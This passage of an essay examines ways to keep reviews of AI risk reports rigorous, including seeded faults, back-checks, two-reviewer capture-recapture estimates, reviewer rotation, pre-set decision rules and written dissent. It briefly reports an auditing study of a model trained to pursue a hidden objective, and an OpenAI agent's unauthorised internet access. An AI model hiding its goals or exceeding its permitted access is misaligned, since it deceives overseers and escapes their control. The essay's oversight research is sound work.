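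This is a serious limit for AI reviews because if a company plants only arithmetic errors, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that nobody tested the version of the model that staff use. The extra trials also made up a quarter of the total, a far larger share than seeded faults could reasonably make up in a safety file. Seeded faults could still improve the work of people who read transcripts or security alerts in bulk, but in a long report they are mainly useful for measuring what reviewers miss.

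Reviewers can miss many of the errors in a written document. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a medical journal sent 607 reviewers papers containing nine deliberate major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the three papers. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough reason to reject a paper, so the figures could understate what they noticed. The test still revealed much more than a record of completed reviews would have, as did the fictitious study that investigators sent to three ethics boards.

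Seeded faults become routine when reviewers learn to recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images from their own airport into which fictitious threats had been inserted. The screeners judged about a third to be flawed or unrealistic, such as one with a gun lying on top of a small purse. This included 65% of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was in a bag. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fictitious threats, but some may have done so by noticing that the image looked fake.

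Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment tested methods and access more than fatigue, but a company could repeat it with the people who assess its real models.

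Planting faults in a real safety file is also risky, because an executive might rely on a false figure. Someone outside the review should keep a list of the faults and remove them from the file before anyone makes a decision.

### Back-checks on a random sample

Back-checks, in which a second person repeats a random sample of the recorded steps, are better suited to finding skipped steps and false records. In Gujarat, they were part of a set of changes that greatly reduced false pollution reports.

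The sample can be fairly small. Suppose 5% of several hundred recorded steps in a release review are false. A random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one false record, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Samples this small are enough to discover that some records are false, but not to measure accurately how many.

KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists shows why the sample must stay secret until the work is finished. Back-checks can also become routine without any cheating, for instance if the second person reads the first result before repeating the step and then sees what they expect. Checkers may also come to favour the steps that are easiest to repeat. A company can prevent much of this by drawing the sample at random and having checkers record their own result before reading the original one.

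### Two reviewers working separately

Two people who read the same file without consulting each other may notice different problems. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) discusses this for software inspections, in which programmers read code or design documents to find defects. It cites a literature review that found inspections catch 57% of defects on average. It also cites an experiment in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four did little better than two.

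Some experiments found that adding a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets, and others did not. A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer assumes the other will catch any mistakes, or if they discuss the file before writing down their findings.

The overlap between two reviewers' separate lists also gives an estimate of how many problems both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count how many in a second catch already have marks.

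### An estimate for a six-monthly risk report

Suppose two reviewers separately read the draft of an AI risk report. Reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B probably finds about half of all the flaws there are. Since B found 10, the estimated total is 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so they probably missed about 4.

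With so few flaws, a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman works better. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects and found this version the most suitable for two reviewers. The 95% margin of error for this estimate is about 6 either way, so the total could plausibly be from 16, the number of flaws already found, to about 25.

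The result also depends on how someone matches the two lists. If one of the six shared flaws is really two different problems, leaving five, the simple formula gives 24 flaws in total and 7 missed. With seven shared flaws, it gives about 17 in total and 2 missed.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to see. If the reviewers compare notes, or share training and blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if some flaws are obvious and others subtle, because both reviewers will find the obvious ones. If the reviewers have different specialities, their lists may overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

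The error can be large. Suppose the report contains 50 flaws, 10 obvious and 40 subtle. A finds 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, while B finds 70% and 7.5%. On average, A will find 12, B will find 10, and they will share about 6. The formula again gives a total of about 20, which implies that the reviewers missed about 4 flaws, when they actually missed about 34.

Tests on real documents confirm that the estimates tend to be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on software requirements documents with a known number of defects. None was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, the researchers recommended a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

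A rough estimate can still help a company decide whether to keep looking for flaws. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document again. A developer could decide beforehand to bring in a third reviewer whenever the first two seem to have found less than 85% of the flaws. Here they found 16 of an estimated 20, or 80%, so the developer would bring in the third reviewer. The method usually underestimates how many flaws remain, so a result above 85% is a weaker reason to stop than a result below it is to continue.

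The company could check the estimate by planting 10 known flaws in the same draft and leaving them out of the figures above. If the two reviewers together catch 8 of the planted flaws, their catch rate is 80%. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, the 16 real flaws they found imply a total of 16 / 0.8, which is again 20.

A test with 10 seeded faults is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so the report could contain 17 to 33 real flaws. The agreement between the two methods is also less reassuring than it looks, because both underestimate the total if the remaining flaws are unusually hard to see.

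More seeded faults would narrow the range. If reviewers caught 32 of 40 over four reports, the range for their catch rate would be about 65% to 90%. But to tell reliably whether that rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, the company would need roughly 80 seeded faults before the fall and another 80 after it, which would take eight years at 10 per report and two reports a year. Reviewers who read hundreds of transcripts a week could go through that many seeded faults in a month or two, so a company could detect fatigue among them much sooner.

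### Rotating reviewers

Rotating reviewers is meant to help when they have become too used to a company's work or too friendly with its staff. The best evidence for it comes from medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared seven years of inspections with later product recalls. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The inspection results also became less reliable at predicting which plants would have recalls.

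INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 US recalls a year, or 20%. That estimate assumes that investigators' familiarity with a plant caused the difference in recalls, but the FDA may have sent the same investigators back to plants that already had problems. The figure for third visits also rests on limited data, since the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

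Research on financial audits is less favourable to rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, to see whether audits got worse as the handover approached and better afterwards. They found no evidence of a decline and little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. Their sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

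This does not show that a partner could safely stay for 20 years, because the rule prevents anyone from staying that long. Audit firms also worked to smooth the handovers by spending more hours on the audit after a change and often having the next partner shadow the current one beforehand.

Changing the whole audit firm may make more difference than changing only the partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the main problem areas that auditors highlighted in their reports on companies in 29 European countries. These areas changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only a little when a new partner did. But a new firm may highlight different problems without finding more.

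Because few organisations are qualified, an AI developer could replace just one of its two outside reviewers each cycle, so that the other already knows the history. The review still becomes a formality if the new reviewer starts from the previous reviewer's notes and changes little besides the dates.

### Reviews that start when something changes

A review on a fixed date may come when nothing has changed, which encourages people to copy the last one. It may also come long after a dangerous change. Airlines avoid this by inspecting aircraft after hard landings as well as at regular intervals. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for AI, with periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. They also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being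 true.

There is little research on whether such triggers improve reviews, but the Hugging Face breach suggests how they could. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised internet access by an agent in May, more than a month before the breach. If OpenAI had a rule that such access suspends approval for similar tests until a named person reviews them, that person would have had to decide then whether to continue, and might still have chosen to.

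The weakness of triggered reviews is that the company usually decides what counts as a trigger, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A fixed date is harder to dispute, so it makes sense to keep scheduled reviews as a backstop.

### Short lists that change with use

Aviation checklists are short because a crew has little time and will skip parts of a long list. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), Atul Gawande describes how Boeing's checklist writers test drafts in flight simulators and keep mainly steps that are dangerous to miss and that pilots sometimes overlook. They also revise the lists after accidents. In January 2008, ice in the fuel system caused a Boeing 777 to lose power just before landing at Heathrow. Boeing wrote a new procedure, and a Delta crew used it successfully that November when an engine lost power over Montana.

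Checklists mainly prevent people from skipping steps, but they can also help inexperienced reviewers judge a narrow question. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool on 119 reports of medical trials. Researchers who had never reviewed such a report used the tool to check whether each one gave essential information. On average, they judged 6.39 of nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 in the journals' usual review. They had also completed a training module, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. The study did not test whether they could spot unexpected problems.

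Hospitals have found that people are more likely to keep using a checklist they can adapt, but they may remove the items whose inconvenience made them useful. A company can't judge an item only by how often it finds something. An item that catches a serious fault in one of every 50 reviews, on average, has a 67% chance of finding nothing in the first 20. Before deleting it, the company should consider how bad that fault would be and whether another check would catch it.

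### Decision rules written before the results

A careful review can have no influence if the people in charge decide what a result means after seeing it. A rule written beforehand makes this harder. Medical research offers some evidence, because large American trials now have to register their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 heart-disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Other things changed too, including the treatments tested, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been able to choose their most favorable outcome.

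Anthropic could have set such a rule before surveying 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. It could have asked for numerical probabilities and decided to run further tests if, say, three people answered above 10%. It would also have had to decide in advance how to count people who changed their minds after a follow-up.

People can still ignore a rule. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a report from AT&T in which staff did not reinspect some software even though the inspection data indicated that they should. Companies can also write a rule so vague that no result triggers it, or change the rule after a result triggers it. A rule with a moderate consequence, such as another two weeks of testing, may be easier to keep than one that halts the company, for the reasons Karnofsky gave about Anthropic's old policy.

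### Written dissent

A reviewer's objection may never reach the person who makes the decision. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against launching in such cold weather. The company initially advised against the launch in writing, but its managers then reversed the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or that the engineers still objected.

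An AI company could let any reviewer add to the file a page of dissent that nobody else may edit, and require the person who approves the release to answer it in writing. This would prevent a manager from removing the objection before it reached the approver, though the approver would not have to agree with it. The Challenger case is only one example, and there is little evidence on how often written dissent changes a decision.

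Dissent becomes a formality if every file includes a box marked "no objections", or if the company assigns someone to object. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Executives can also publish a criticism without acting on it, as Anthropic partly did with Claude's comments on its August 2026 report.

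### Telling reviewers what they missed

The largest body of evidence on whether feedback improves people's work comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, last updated in 2026, covers 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors. In a typical study, researchers measured how often doctors followed a recommended practice, such as prescribing the right drug, and then showed them the results.

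Feedback usually helped a little. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points. Feedback seemed to work better when it covered an individual's work rather than the team's, compared it with that of the best performers, came from a colleague the person knew, and included a plan for improvement.

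Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the researchers expected. People may stop reading a report that arrives every month, or researchers may have repeated feedback when the problem was harder to fix. The evidence for this association comes from comparing different studies, so it is weaker than the evidence that feedback helps on average.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 journal reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not clearly improve the quality of their reviews, though the results varied considerably. The feedback was an editor's rating of the review. A list of the errors the reviewer had missed might have been more useful.

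An AI company could make such lists from back-checks, seeded faults and later incidents. For example, after Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological weapons filters, it could have told everyone who had reviewed that part of the February report which question would have exposed the gap.

### What a developer could publish

Outsiders learn much more about how AI models perform in tests than about how well the reviewers did their work. A developer could publish a few figures about the review with each risk report or system card. The entries below are invented.

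| Measure | Possible entry | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Two: a launch delayed by nine days, and one internal use suspended | Propose a plan that nobody wants, then withdraw it |
| Flaws found per cycle | 16, three of them serious | Count trivial errors, or split one flaw into several |
| Seeded faults caught | 8 of 10 | Plant obvious faults, or warn the reviewers |
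| Hours per reviewer | Median 34, lowest 6 | Log hours that nobody spent reading |
| Time between findings and launch | Last serious finding 12 days before launch | Leave out late findings, or save them for the next report |

Logged hours are probably the easiest measure to game, because a reviewer can leave a file open all afternoon, but they still help expose impossible claims. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 186-page August report would take just over six hours to read, so a person who logged one hour could not have read it all closely.

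The number of flaws reported is nearly as easy to manipulate. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors required to find a minimum number of defects may stop once they reach it. If an honest count falls, the catch rate for seeded faults would help show whether the draft got better or the reviewers got worse, especially if an outsider chose the faults.

The number of changed decisions is the best indicator of whether a review matters, but only if the company records its plan before the review begins. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would clearly count as a changed decision. But if a company set a target of two changes a year, it would soon make small changes just to meet the target.

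The time between findings and launch is perhaps the hardest figure to fake, because launch dates are public and outside reviewers can keep dated copies of their findings. It would also show how many outside reviews arrive too late.

### What AI developers have adopted

By December 2026, the leading developers had mostly adopted the designs that fit easily into a release schedule. New models trigger reviews at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic also has a fixed schedule for its risk reports. Capability thresholds are a form of decision rule, but the companies can reword them. Since February, Anthropic has tied fewer of its own actions to them.

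Other designs exist only in part. OpenAI plans occasional deeper studies to validate its quicker tests, which would work somewhat like back-checks. Anthropic must make a comparison with its last account of its safeguards, which gives some feedback on earlier reviews. METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic, but this does not guarantee that a junior employee's objection reaches the chief executive.

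The main commitments in these companies' frameworks do not include seeding faults to test the people who approve releases, rotating reviewers regularly, or publishing figures on reviewers' work. Outside reviews also have not produced the overlapping lists of flaws needed to estimate how many were missed. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report covered different sections, so nobody can compare what they found.

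Anthropic could try the two-reviewer estimate without hiring anyone. Colleagues and some outsiders already comment on drafts of its risk reports, so it would only need to ask two or more of them, preferably four, to list the flaws they find before seeing anyone else's comments.
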